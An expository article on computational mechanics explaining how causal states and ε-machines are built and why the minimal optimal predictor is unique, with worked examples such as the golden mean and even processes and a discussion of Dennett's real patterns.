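# Causal states and ε-machines: unique minimal predictive models and the choice of what to observe

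## Predicting a process, and the problem of several good descriptions

Computational mechanics is a mathematical theory of prediction. The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young set out its basic ideas in 1989. Given a stream of observations, such as daily weather or the readings of an instrument, the theory addresses how much of the past an observer must remember to forecast the future as well as possible. The answer is a small abstract machine, the ε-machine ("epsilon-machine"), whose states are groups of pasts that lead to the same forecast. "Computational" refers to how a process stores and transforms information, not to running simulations.

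The theory includes a theorem that, for a given stream of observations, only one smallest model predicts as well as possible. This uniqueness is attractive to anyone who wonders at which level to describe a system. Physics, biology and psychology often describe the same thing at different levels of detail, and several of the descriptions predict well. The theorem might settle which description belongs to the system, or it might only move the choice to the decision about what to observe.

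### Processes and summaries of the past

The raw material is a *process*, which Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, define as a probability distribution over sequences of symbols that run endlessly in both directions. The *alphabet* is the set of symbols that can occur: heads and tails for a coin, rain and dry for a very simple weather record. Cut the sequence at the present moment, and everything before the cut is the *past* and everything after it the *future*. At midnight tonight the past runs up to and includes today's weather, and the future begins tomorrow. The theory also assumes that the process is *stationary*, meaning that the probabilities do not depend on the date: three wet days in a row are as likely in one stretch of the record as in any other. (Real weather has seasons and fails this.)

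Most of the examples use a toy climate with wet and dry days. Each day repeats the previous day's weather with probability 3/4 and switches with probability 1/4, so in the long run half the days are wet.

A forecaster who does not keep the whole past has to summarise it, and a summary sorts pasts into groups. A *partition* puts every past in exactly one group. For example, it might separate pasts that end in rain from those that end dry. A *refinement* of a partition splits its groups further without mixing them. Sorting by the last two days, for example, refines sorting by the last one. Any function of the past defines a partition, because it groups together the pasts that give it the same value. This includes any fixed forecasting rule that uses only the past record.

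To compare summaries one needs a measure of uncertainty. *Entropy* supplies it, in bits:

H[X] = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x),

where the sum runs over the possible values x. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47. *Conditional entropy*, H[X|Y] = H[X,Y] − H[Y], is the average uncertainty that remains in X for someone who knows Y. In the toy climate tomorrow's weather has an entropy of 1 bit, and about 0.81 bits for someone who knows today's. *Mutual information*, I[X;Y] = H[X] − H[X|Y], is the size of that drop. Today's weather carries about 0.19 bits about tomorrow's, whereas one toss of a fair coin carries nothing about the next.

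A *sufficient statistic* is a summary that keeps all the information in the data about the quantity of interest. In the toy climate, today's weather is sufficient for predicting the rest of the record, since knowing that it rained last Tuesday doesn't improve a forecast that already uses today's weather. A *sufficient predictor* is a summary of the past that is sufficient for predicting futures of every length (the original papers use the word "prescient"). Discarding information never reduces uncertainty, so no summary can predict better than the full past, and a sufficient predictor does equally well. It need not be compact, since the last two days of weather are also sufficient, as is the entire past.

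The last term is *hidden Markov model*, a source of symbols with a set of states that nobody observes. The jumps between states have fixed probabilities, and so do the symbols that each jump emits. Suppose somebody out of sight has two coins, one fair and one heavily biased towards heads. They toss one repeatedly and now and then swap it for the other, and the audience hears only "heads" or "tails". A run of heads makes it more likely that the biased coin is in use but never proves it.

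### One gas, three descriptions

A sealed box of chlorine a few centimetres across can be described at several levels of detail. Wallace (2024) works through a case of this kind in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*. The finest description he considers lists the position and velocity of each atom or molecule, six numbers for each of on the order of 10²⁴ particles, and Newton's laws determine how these change over time. A coarser description replaces the atoms with density, pressure and temperature, which vary smoothly from place to place in the box and change according to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid dynamics. Once the gas has settled down, a still coarser description, consisting of a single temperature, the volume and the amount of gas, is enough to predict the pressure on the walls.

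All three descriptions predict well. The coarse ones are not mistakes, since physicists have derived much of fluid dynamics from the atomic account, most completely for dilute gases. Declaring that only the bottom level is real does not help. Wallace points out that the theory of atoms is not the bottom level either, because it rests on quantum mechanics, which rests on field theories that physicists regard as approximations to something still unknown. A rule that excludes fluids for not being at the bottom level would also exclude atoms and people.

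The multiple-levels worry is that when a system has good predictive descriptions at several levels, predictive success does not select one. The three accounts of the gas are compatible and answer different questions, so an engineer who only wants the wall pressure can easily choose among them. The worry matters to anyone who hopes that prediction will reveal *the* states of the system, those it has regardless of what anyone asks about it. The molecular account is more detailed and the temperature account is more economical, but predictive success does not determine how much detail to give up for economy.

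### Dennett's real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) addresses a version of this problem in the philosophy of mind. People predict one another very successfully by attributing beliefs and desires. Dennett asked in what sense a belief is real if it need not correspond to any particular structure in the brain, and he answered with a general test for whether a pattern is real.

His first example is a printed frame of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, where ten black dots alternate with ten white ones and random noise has flipped some of them. Sending the frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. A frame with little noise can be sent in a much shorter message that describes the alternating pattern and lists the exceptions. In the noisiest frame, which came from the same program, the list of exceptions is long enough to cancel the saving. On Dennett's account, a pattern is real if some description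 of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot copy, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that anyone who can predict a sequence can also compress it, though the reverse does not always hold.

The same test applies to levels of description. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule, an observer can compute every cell's future state. The observer can also track "gliders", five-cell shapes that travel diagonally across the grid. If the grid contains a chess-playing computer built from gliders and similar parts, the observer can ignore the cells and predict the computer's move by working out what a good move would be. Each higher level requires far less computation but adds some risk of error, because stray debris can wreck a glider or the whole computer.

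Dennett explicitly allows trading away accuracy. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but works much harder for each prediction. Both get rich. Brown calls the simpler pattern a mere appearance, and Jones replies that an illusion would have left him broke. Dennett sides with neither. He then considers a harder case, in which two interpretations of one person's beliefs do equally well over the long run but disagree about a crucial act. He concludes that there could be "two different, but equally real, patterns" in the same data, and that the observer chooses between them on practical grounds.

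So several patterns can pass the test, since it only requires a description shorter than the verbatim copy. Which description is shortest depends on how many bits each error adds. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* (Gładziejewski, 2025) gives the example of the string 0110111001101110. Ignoring the word "repeat" and counting one bit per error, the rule "repeat 01" takes 2 bits to state and gets 10 of the 16 symbols wrong, for a total of 12 bits. "Repeat 01101111" takes 8 bits and makes 2 errors, for a total of 10. Copying out the string takes 16. (A rule the paper does not list, "repeat 01101110", takes 8 bits and makes no errors.) At half a bit per error, however, "repeat 01" falls to 7 bits and becomes the shortest. If the aim is to reproduce the string exactly, the number of bits needed to encode the corrections determines how much each error adds. Jones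 and Brown do not have that aim, so Gładziejewski lets the user's goals and limits decide how much detail to lose and how much effort to spend.

Shalizi and Crutchfield credit Dennett as the first, as far as they know, to base an account of patterns on predictors that tolerate error. They object that he works with a single configuration and blurs it with noise. They prefer to work with the whole distribution over sequences, where randomness is easy to describe, since a coin toss can be modelled by tossing a coin. In their version, a summary of the past captures a pattern if, for some length L, it leaves the next L symbols less uncertain than L independent draws would be. This is also only a threshold. In the toy climate, a forecaster who looks at yesterday and ignores today meets it by cutting the uncertainty about tomorrow from 1 bit to about 0.95.

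Fewer descriptions qualify if the forecaster must first predict as well as the full past allows, and only then use as little memory as possible. Dennett does not impose this order of priorities. Jones's description fails the first requirement, because some of what it treats as noise is predictable. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a Dennett collection, made the connection early, noting that a method existed for building a minimal model with all the available predictive power, but that nobody had yet proved the model unique, "so Quine is saved for another day". The philosopher W. V. Quine had argued that rival translations of a language can fit all the evidence equally well, and Dennett's tolerance of rival patterns descends from that argument. Uniqueness was later proved for a fixed process, but a physical system such as a box of gas defines a fixed process only after somebody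 decides what to record.

### Where the theory came from

The central quantity is older than the name "computational mechanics". In 1986 the physicist Peter Grassberger defined it as true measure complexity, which he later called forecasting complexity. His *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012), a reprint of lectures from 1989, explains it as the average amount of information about the past that a forecaster must store at any moment to make an optimal forecast. It measures how hard the best forecast is to make, rather than how good that forecast can be, which entropy measures. A fair coin has zero forecasting complexity because the best forecast is a guess, which requires no memory.

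Crutchfield came to the subject from chaos theory. In *The Origins of Computational Mechanics*, Crutchfield (2017) recalls how he and his colleagues learned to reconstruct the geometry of chaotic systems from a series of measurements, and then tried to recover the equations of motion. The second method failed badly whenever the researcher chose the wrong mathematical form to fit, and it did not indicate a better one. The 1989 paper with Young, *Inferring Statistical Complexity*, aimed to remove that subjective choice by grouping pasts according to the futures they lead to. The researcher still had to choose a grid to lay over a continuous system before recording any symbols. The ε in "ε-machine" originally stood for the mesh size of that grid, according to Grassberger (2017) in *Some comments on computational mechanics, complexity measures, and all that*.

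The 1986 and 1989 papers did not prove that the construction yields the least possible memory. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved minimality and uniqueness in their 1999 paper, which appeared in a journal in 2001.

Grassberger and Crutchfield began a public quarrel over credit for these ideas in 2017, nearly three decades after Crutchfield's paper with Young. Grassberger holds that the causal states, the ε-machine and its complexity measure are his own 1986 constructions under new names. He has outside support on the measure, since *Predictability, complexity and learning* equates his quantity with Crutchfield's "statistical complexity". The survey *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* credits Crutchfield and Young with an effective procedure for finding the states. Grassberger answers that he already had one, adapted from automata theory. Crutchfield dismisses Grassberger's priority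 claims as "false memories".

The technical part of the dispute matters more for the theorem. In *On three papers by Jurgens & Crutchfield*, Grassberger (2024) argues that the theory should group finite pasts, because a forecaster in practice sees only a finite past. Shalizi and Crutchfield's proofs group infinite pasts. Crutchfield had already replied in 2017 that finite and infinite pasts define different kinds of state, each suited to a different question.

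The theory establishes less than the word "causal" in "causal state" suggests. Shalizi and Crutchfield write that causality enters "only in an extremely weak sense", which they take from David Hume, where one class of event causes another if the second always follows the first. They then loosen "always" to a probability, so that a causal state is a condition with a definite distribution of possible successors. Establishing this requires no intervention. A falling barometer precedes rain in this sense and is useful to a forecaster, although pushing the needle down by hand will not bring rain. Shalizi and Crutchfield consider the weakness an advantage because it keeps the notion open to empirical test. They also call the states "causally efficacious", which is bolder, but the lemma behind that phrase concerns only conditional probabilities. It shows that, given the present state, earlier states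 make no difference to later ones. Shalizi is more guarded in his notebook page on the subject, also titled *Computational Mechanics* (1999), where he warns that the measurements may leave out the causally important variables altogether.

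## How causal states and the ε-machine are built

Building an ε-machine requires sorting the pasts into causal states and then working out how each new symbol moves the process from one state to another. The construction requires the exact probability of every string of symbols, which a finite record never provides.

### Sorting pasts by their futures

Two pasts u and v belong to the same causal state if and only if

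P(w | u) = P(w | v) for every string w of future symbols, whatever its length.

If pasts u and v are equivalent, a forecaster should make the same forecasts after seeing either one, for tomorrow and for any longer stretch. This relation between pasts is an *equivalence relation*: every past is equivalent to itself, if u is equivalent to v then v is equivalent to u, and two pasts that are each equivalent to a third are equivalent to each other. Any equivalence relation defines a partition, and this one partitions the pasts into causal states. The toy climate has two causal states, one containing every past that ends in a wet day and the other containing every past that ends in a dry day. Different causal states imply different forecasts, because pasts that imply the same forecasts belong to the same state by definition.

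Any particular infinite past u usually has probability zero, so the ordinary formula for the conditional probability P(w | u) would divide by zero. Travers and Crutchfield (2011), in *Equivalence of History and Generator ϵ-Machines*, instead define P(w | u) as the limit of the probability of w given the last n symbols of u as n grows. They prove that this limit exists for all pasts except a set whose total probability is zero.

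Shalizi (2016), in *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes*, counts at least six independent inventions of some version of this grouping. The earliest he knows of is by the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who applied it in the 1960s to explanations rather than to sequences in time. The most mathematically complete is by the probabilist Frank Knight in 1975, well before the papers that Grassberger and Crutchfield quarrel over.

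The phrase "whatever its length" matters, because two pasts can agree about the next symbol and disagree about later ones. Consider a process that repeats 001 forever, with an unknown starting point. Its pasts end in 1, in 10 or in 100:

| Past ends in | Next symbol | Next two | Next three |
|---|---|---|---|
| …1 | 0 | 00 | 001 |
| …10 | 0 | 01 | 010 |
| …100 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

A forecaster who predicts only the next symbol can merge the pasts that end in 1 with those that end in 10, which leaves two groups. Looking two symbols ahead splits the merged group, and looking three ahead splits nothing more. In the general case, as Shalizi and Crutchfield describe it, looking further ahead either refines the previous partition or leaves it unchanged, and the causal states are the limit of this sequence of partitions. Travers and Crutchfield cite processes that have finitely many groups when looking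 one symbol ahead but infinitely many causal states.

### Adding the transitions

When a new symbol arrives, the past grows by one symbol and may land in a different causal state. For each symbol s, the *labelled transition probability*

T_ij(s) = P(next symbol is s and next state is j | present state is i)

records how often this happens. The causal states together with these probabilities make up the ε-machine. One can draw it as a diagram with a circle for each state and an arrow for each possible transition, labelled with a symbol and a probability.

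The arrows obey a strong restriction. From a given state, each symbol leads to only one next state, which is the property called unifilarity. (Shalizi and Crutchfield's paper uses the automata theorists' word, "deterministic", which is confusing for a machine full of probabilities.) The proof takes a few lines. Let u and v be pasts in the same causal state, let a be a symbol that can come next, and write ua for the past u with a added at the end. For any later string w, the string aw is itself a possible future, so the definition of a causal state gives

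P(aw | u) = P(aw | v).

The probability of seeing a and then w is the probability of a, times the probability of w once a has joined the past:

P(a | u) · P(w | ua) = P(a | v) · P(w | va).

Since u and v are equivalent, P(a | u) equals P(a | v), and these factors cancel. That leaves P(w | ua) = P(w | va) for every w, so ua and va belong to the same causal state.

Because of this result, a forecaster can safely keep only the present causal state and discard the other details of the past. Shalizi considers whether a later observation could make a discarded detail relevant again, and uses the same proof to show that it can't, because the old state and the new symbol always determine the new state.

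The cancellation also gives a stopping rule for the refinement. If lengthening the future from L symbols to L+1 splits no group, then no longer future will split one. Suppose u and v give the same probabilities for the next L+1 symbols. Then, for any possible next symbol a, ua and va give the same probabilities for the L symbols after a. Because the groups for L and L+1 are the same, ua and va also give the same probabilities for the L+1 symbols after a. So u and v give the same probabilities for the next L+2 symbols, and repeating the argument extends this to any number. In the 001 process, lengthening the future from two symbols to three splits no group, so the refinement is finished.

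A second consequence is that the causal states form a *Markov chain*, a sequence in which the present state alone determines the probabilities for the next one. The earlier states depend only on the past, and once the present state is known, the past adds nothing to a forecast of the next symbol. Since that symbol and the present state together fix the next state, the earlier states add nothing to a forecast of the next state. The causal states form a Markov chain even when the observed process is, in Shalizi's words, "non-Markovian and ugly".

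### The golden mean process

The golden mean process produces 0s and 1s with no two 0s in a row. After a 1, each symbol has probability 1/2, and after a 0 the next symbol is always 1. The name comes from the number of allowed strings, which is 2 for length one, 3 for length two, 5 for length three and 8 for length four. The ratio of successive counts approaches the golden mean, about 1.618.

Because the rule depends only on the last symbol, all pasts that end in 1 give the same probabilities for the future, and so do all pasts that end in 0. These probabilities differ between the two groups, since a 0 can follow a 1 but not another 0. The process therefore has two causal states, A for pasts that end in 1 and B for pasts that end in 0. From A, the process emits 1 and stays in A with probability 1/2, or emits 0 and moves to B with probability 1/2. From B, it always emits 1 and moves to A.

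To find how often each state occurs, note that the process enters B only from A, and does so on half of its visits to A. So B is half as common as A, and the probabilities are 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. The *statistical complexity*, Cμ, is the entropy of the causal states:

Cμ = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits.

This is Grassberger's forecasting complexity, the memory an exact predictor needs. Here it is slightly less than 1 bit because the two states are not equally common.

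The *entropy rate*, hμ, is the uncertainty about the next symbol that remains for someone who knows the entire past. Knowing the causal state is just as good, so one can average over the states. In A the next symbol is a fair coin toss, worth 1 bit, and in B it is certain:

hμ = (2/3)·1 + (1/3)·0 = 2/3 bit per symbol.

The *excess entropy*, E, is the mutual information between the whole past and the whole future. In this process, E equals the information one symbol gives about the next, because earlier symbols don't help predict the future once the last symbol is known. A single symbol is 0 one time in three, so its entropy is 0.918 bits. Knowing the previous symbol reduces the entropy to 0.667 bits. E is the difference, about 0.252 bits.

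### The even process

In the even process, 1s come in blocks of even length, with 0s between the blocks. The ε-machine has the same shape as the golden mean machine, and Crutchfield (2025), in *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts*, remarks that a simple relabelling of the transitions separates them:

| Transition | Probability | Symbol in the golden mean process | Symbol in the even process |
|---|---|---|---|
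| A to A | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| A to B | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| B to A | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The golden mean process and the even process can both be generated by tossing a fair coin repeatedly and writing down each result in code. Writing heads as 1 and tails as 01 gives the golden mean process, while writing heads as 0 and tails as 11 gives the even process. Each toss supplies 1 bit and takes up 1.5 symbols on average, so hμ is 2/3 bit per symbol for both processes. Both also have state probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, so Cμ is about 0.918 bits for each.

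To predict the even process, a forecaster counts the 1s since the last 0. If the count is even (zero included), the process is in state A and either symbol may follow. If it is odd, the process is in state B and the next symbol must be 1. The record contains only 0s and 1s, and the distinction between even and odd comes from the equivalence relation.

No fixed window of recent symbols always reveals the state. A window that contains a 0 does, but a window of ten 1s might begin at the start of a pair or in the middle of one. Such a window has probability 1/32, and it leaves the odds at two to one in favour of A, the same as before any symbols were seen. Longer windows leave the state uncertain less often. An infinite past contains a 0 with probability 1, so the two causal states are well defined. A forecaster who keeps one yes-or-no answer, updated with each symbol, therefore predicts slightly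 better than one who keeps the last thousand symbols and starts afresh from them each time, though the difference is minute.

The uncertainty about the next symbol, in bits, shows the contrast:

| Recent symbols known | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden mean process | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Even process | 0.918 | 0.874 | 0.792 | 0.770 | 0.730 | 0.675 |

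Both rows converge to hμ, but the even process reaches it only in the limit of infinitely long windows. The table also gives a second way to compute E, which Crutchfield writes as the sum of the gaps between these figures and hμ over all window lengths from zero upwards. This sum is the total extra uncertainty of an observer who starts watching now, compared with one who has always been watching. In the golden mean process, the new observer has extra uncertainty about the first symbol only, which again gives 0.252 bits. In the even process, the gaps are 0.252, 0.208, 0.126, 0.104 and so on, and they add up to 0.918 bits, so E equals Cμ.

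### Why E never exceeds Cμ

E can equal Cμ but cannot be larger. The causal state keeps everything in the past that bears on the future, so the information that the past carries about the future is the same as the information that the causal state carries about it. One variable cannot carry more information about another than its own entropy, and the entropy of the causal state is Cμ. Hence

E = I[causal state; future] ≤ H[causal state] = Cμ.

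The shortfall, Cμ − E, is the uncertainty about the present causal state that would remain for someone who could see the entire future. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2025) uses the established name for it, *crypticity*. The even process has zero crypticity because someone who sees the future can count the 1s before the next 0, and the count is odd exactly when the process is in the middle of a pair.

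In the golden mean process the future is less informative. If the next symbol is 0, the present state must be A. If it is 1, which happens two times in three, A and B are equally likely, and later symbols can't distinguish them because the 1 leaves the process in A whichever state it came from. The remaining uncertainty is 2/3 × 1 bit, the difference between 0.918 and 0.252.

Shalizi and Crutchfield give the formula Cμ = E + R·hμ for processes in which the last R symbols determine the causal state and each allowed block of R symbols corresponds to a different state. In the golden mean process R is 1, so the gap between Cμ and E equals hμ. The even process has no finite R, so the formula does not apply to it.

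For a fair coin, every past gives the same probabilities for the future, so all pasts fall into one causal state. That state has probability 1, so the entropy over states, Cμ, is zero, even though hμ takes its highest possible value for two symbols. A biased coin also has one causal state and zero Cμ. The 001 process, by contrast, has no randomness but needs log₂ 3 bits of memory to keep track of three equally common positions in the cycle.

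| Process | Causal states | Cμ (bits) | hμ (bits per symbol) | E (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Repeating 001 | 3 | 1.585 | 0 | 1.585 |
| Toy climate | 2 | 1 | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| Golden mean | 2 | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.252 |
| Even | 2 | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.918 |

One can compute E from the symbols without building any states, but it is only a lower bound on what an exact predictor must store, so Shalizi and Crutchfield warn against treating it as the amount of memory in a process. The bound can be very loose. Jurgens and Crutchfield point out that a process can look almost like independent coin tosses and still need a large memory for the last small gain in predictive accuracy. The toy climate is a mild example. If each day repeated the previous day's weather with probability 0.51 instead of 0.75, E would drop to about 0.0003 bits, but the two causal states would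 remain and Cμ would still be 1 bit. The states merge, and Cμ falls to zero, only at exactly 0.50, because any difference between their forecasts, however small, keeps them separate.

### Starting from the machine instead

So far the process has come first and the machine second. Travers and Crutchfield also define the ε-machine in the opposite direction, as a hidden Markov model that generates a process. The model must have finitely many states and satisfy three conditions:

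- A path of transitions leads from any state to any other.
- The model is unifilar.
- For any two states, some string of symbols is more probable from one than from the other.

They prove that the two definitions give the same machine whenever the set of causal states and the alphabet are finite and the process is stationary and *ergodic*, meaning that one sufficiently long record reveals all its probabilities.

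The first half of the proof shows that if a model meets the conditions, its states are the causal states. As an observer who knows the model watches its output, the probability they assign concentrates on a single state, so an infinite past identifies the present state with probability 1. By the third condition, different states imply different futures, so grouping pasts by their futures recovers the model's states. The second half shows that the causal states meet the conditions. They are unifilar by the cancellation argument, they differ in their futures by definition, and ergodicity ensures that they are all connected.

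The three conditions can be checked from a diagram, without reasoning about infinite pasts. In the diagram of the even process, state A can produce a 0 and state B cannot, each state has at most one outgoing arrow per symbol, and each state leads to the other, so the diagram is an ε-machine. The check is just as quick in a harder case from Travers and Crutchfield, in which someone alternates between two coins of different bias. The long-run frequencies in an infinite past would prove which coin comes next, but no finite string of results does. The two-state diagram still meets all three conditions.

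A unifilar model that fails only the third condition is easy to repair. Travers and Crutchfield give a four-state model of a process in which every second symbol is a 1 and the symbols in between are random. Its states form two pairs, and the two states in each pair have identical futures. Merging each pair leaves the two-state ε-machine.

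## Why the smallest exact predictor is unique

Merging states that have identical futures makes a model smaller without making it less accurate. No two causal states have identical futures, so none can be merged this way. Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorem shows that no smaller summary of the past predicts as well as the causal states, and no other summary of the same size does either. The proof uses little more than conditional entropy, and the golden mean process, in which a 0 never follows another 0, illustrates each step.

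| What the forecaster keeps | Probabilities of the groups | Memory (bits) | Uncertainty about the next symbol (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.918 |
| The symbol before last | 2/3, 1/3 | 0.918 | 0.874 |
| The last symbol (the causal state) | 2/3, 1/3 | 0.918 | 0.667 |
| The last two symbols | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.585 | 0.667 |
| The whole past | – | infinite | 0.667 |

A summary sorts pasts into groups, and "memory" here means the entropy of those groups. The last two symbols can be 11, 01 or 10, all equally common, so remembering them takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits.

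### No summary beats the full past

Let R be the group in which some summary puts the past, and let F be the next L symbols, for any L. (The entropy of the whole infinite future is usually infinite, so the proof works with finite stretches of every length.) The past determines R, so someone who already knows the past learns nothing more from R. Hence

H[F | past] = H[F | past, R] ≤ H[F | R].

The inequality holds because extra knowledge never raises uncertainty on average. Shalizi and Crutchfield call this result the Old Country Lemma. A forecaster would like to leave as much of the past behind as possible, but nothing predicts better than the whole past. In the golden mean process, the lower bound on uncertainty about the next symbol is 0.667 bits, and a forecaster who remembers nothing is 0.252 bits above it.

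The causal states reach the bound because all pasts in one causal state give F the same probabilities. The state S therefore yields the same forecast as the past, so H[F | S] = H[F | past] for every L. In the golden mean process, the last two symbols also reach the bound, so accuracy alone does not uniquely identify the causal states.

### Rivals must subdivide the causal states

Suppose a rival summary is also a sufficient predictor, meaning that it reaches the bound for every L. By the *refinement lemma*, each of its groups must then lie inside a single causal state, apart from pasts whose total probability is zero. For example, the two-symbol summary's groups 11 and 01 both lie in state A, where the last symbol is 1, and its group 10 is state B.

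The summary that keeps only the symbol before last uses exactly as much memory as the causal states but predicts worse. If that symbol was 0, the last one must be 1, and the process is in A. If it was 1, the last symbol is equally likely to be 1 or 0, so this group mixes A and B equally. Within this group, knowing the state would leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the next symbol in A and none in B, an average of 0.5 bits. Knowing only the group leaves 0.811 bits, because the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/4. The process is in the mixed group two thirds of the time, so the overall uncertainty rises from 0.667 bits with the causal states to 0.874 bits with this summary.

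In general, the forecast for a mixed group is a weighted average of the forecasts of its causal states. If causal state i has probability λᵢ within the group and leaves an uncertainty Hᵢ about F, then

H[mixture] ≥ Σ λᵢ Hᵢ.

The difference between the two sides is the mutual information, within the group, between the causal state and F. It is zero only if all the causal states in the group give F the same probabilities. But any two different causal states give some string w different probabilities. When L is the length of w, a group that mixes them leaves more uncertainty than the bound allows, so the summary is not a sufficient predictor.

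The causal state is therefore a function of the rival's group, S = g(R). The reverse need not hold, because the last two symbols could be either 11 or 01 when the process is in A.

### From smallest to unique

A function of R cannot have more entropy than R, so

Cμ = H[S] = H[g(R)] ≤ H[R].

This is the minimality theorem. The two-symbol summary stores 0.667 bits more than Cμ because in state A, which has probability 2/3, it also records whether the symbol before last was a 0 or a 1, an extra bit that does not help predict the future.

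Now suppose that a rival sufficient predictor needs no more memory than the causal states, so that H[R] = H[S]. Mutual information is the same in both directions:

H[S] − H[S|R] = H[R] − H[R|S].

R determines S, so H[S|R] is zero. H[S] and H[R] are equal by assumption, so H[R|S] is also zero, which means S determines R. The two partitions therefore match group for group, again except on pasts of total probability zero, as the uniqueness theorem states.

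The subtraction makes sense only if Cμ is finite. Shalizi's *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* gives an argument that avoids comparing entropies. A sufficient predictor is *minimal* if one can calculate it from any other sufficient predictor. The causal states S are minimal by the refinement lemma. If R is also minimal, one can calculate R from S and S from R, so they partition the pasts the same way.

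Neither proof assumes that simpler models are better. The definition of a causal state does not involve size, and *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* points out that minimality follows from the definition without appeal to Occam's razor.

The partition of the pasts is unique, though the names of the states are arbitrary. For machines with finitely many states, renaming preserves the long-run probability of each state, the probabilities of the symbols it emits, and the next state that each symbol leads to (Wieczyński, 2026, *Identifiability of finite-state ε-machines from finite summaries*). The exception for pasts of probability zero does not make any actual forecast worse. In the even process, for instance, a past consisting entirely of 1s has no last 0 from which to start counting, so a rival may assign it to either state.

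The theorem does not identify a mechanism, since a relay or a pencil mark could store the distinction between A and B equally well. It covers only models whose hidden state is a function of the past, and some models outside this class are smaller than the ε-machine. It also applies to only one direction of time. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that reading a record backwards can produce different causal states with a different Cμ, although the entropy rate stays the same.

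### Other ways to measure memory

Shannon's entropy is only one way to measure memory, so minimality might depend on that choice. Loomis and Crutchfield (2018), in *Strong and Weak Optimizations in Classical and Quantum Models of Stochastic Processes*, proved that it does not, at least among unifilar models with finitely many states. They considered the Rényi entropies,

H_α = (1/(1−α)) log₂ Σ pᵢ^α,

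where pᵢ is the probability of state i and the number α sets how much weight common states receive relative to rare ones. Three values of α have simple meanings, and the golden mean process gives these figures in bits:

| Measure of memory | Causal states | Last two symbols |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0: log₂ of the number of states | 1 | 1.585 |
| α → 1: Shannon entropy | 0.918 | 1.585 |
| α → ∞: −log₂ of the largest state probability | 0.585 | 1.585 |

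Among models of this kind, the ε-machine has the lowest Rényi entropy of every order. Any rival is an ε-machine with some of its states split, and splitting spreads the same probability over more states, which never lowers a Rényi entropy. To recover the ε-machine from a rival, Loomis and Crutchfield merge states that give the same probabilities for future observations. They adapted this procedure from a standard method for shrinking finite automata, which are machines that accept or reject strings without probabilities. Computer scientists had already proved minimality and uniqueness theorems for those machines, as Shalizi and Crutchfield acknowledge.

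The causal states are also at least as predictable as the states of any other sufficient predictor. If S′ and R′ are the next values of S and R, then H[S′|S] ≤ H[R′|R]. For example, a forecaster who needlessly remembers the last toss of a fair coin has 1 bit of uncertainty about their next state, whereas the coin's single causal state never changes. The two sides can be equal, as in the golden mean process, where both the two-symbol summary and the causal states give 0.667 bits.

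### How far ahead the forecaster looks

The refinement lemma relies on a string w to which two causal states assign different probabilities, and w may be long. A forecaster of only the next L symbols can merge states whose predictions differ only beyond those symbols. In the 001 process, merging the pasts that end in 1 with those that end in 10 cuts the memory for a one-symbol forecast from 1.585 bits to 0.918. Shalizi and Crutchfield accordingly describe the causal states as optimal for "the hardest job", predicting futures of all lengths.

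The saving comes with a catch. Suppose the forecaster remembers only that the past belongs to the merged group, and then sees a 0. The new past might end in 10, in which case the next symbol is 0, or in 100, in which case it is 1. Without going back to the record, the forecaster cannot tell. Shalizi and Shalizi, in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*, state the general result. If a summary predicts the next symbol as well as possible, and its present value and the next symbol are enough to update it, then it is sufficient for the whole future. For two symbols a and b,

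P(ab | past) = P(a | R) · P(b | R′),

where R′ is the value of the summary after a arrives. Since R and a determine R′, the summary R already contains the probability of both symbols, and repeating the step extends this to any length. The smaller memory therefore suits someone who makes a single forecast, or who keeps the full record on file. Someone who forecasts only one symbol at a time, but does so indefinitely from memory alone, needs at least Cμ.

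When a process has finitely many causal states, the forecaster can find them by comparing predictions up to a finite length instead of all lengths. The forecaster starts with one group containing every past. By the stopping rule for the refinement, each extra symbol of future must split at least one group until only the causal states remain. A process with r causal states therefore needs at most r − 1 symbols to distinguish them all, a bound that Wieczyński proves by linear algebra. The golden mean and even processes have two causal states each, so even the best one-symbol forecast needs both. There is no such bound when a process has infinitely many causal states.

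Whether a forecaster needs the causal states also depends on the task. Suppose the task is to guess the next symbol of the golden mean process, with a point for each correct guess. After a 0 the next symbol is always 1, and after a 1 the two symbols are equally likely, so always guessing 1 is a best strategy. It is right two-thirds of the time and needs no memory. Knowing the causal state would give better probabilities for the next symbol but would not raise the score. Shalizi and Crutchfield concede that it is easy to devise tasks whose best rule makes no use of causal states. But Shalizi cites a theorem of David Blackwell and M. A. Girshick that the best strategy under any scoring rule needs only a sufficient statistic. The causal states are a sufficient statistic, so they are enough for any forecasting task.

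### What the theorem assumes

Shalizi and Crutchfield list six restrictions on their results:

- The forecaster knows the exact probability of every string.
- The observations take discrete values.
- Time advances in discrete steps.
- The data form a single series, with no extent in space.
- The process is stationary.
- Predictions use only the past of the process itself.

The ε-machine is unique even when we don't know the exact probabilities that define it, though not knowing them makes it harder to find. Shalizi and Shalizi describe an algorithm that estimates causal states from a record. Its estimates converge on the true states as the record grows if the process is suitably regular over time and has finitely many causal states, each of which can be revealed by some finite string.

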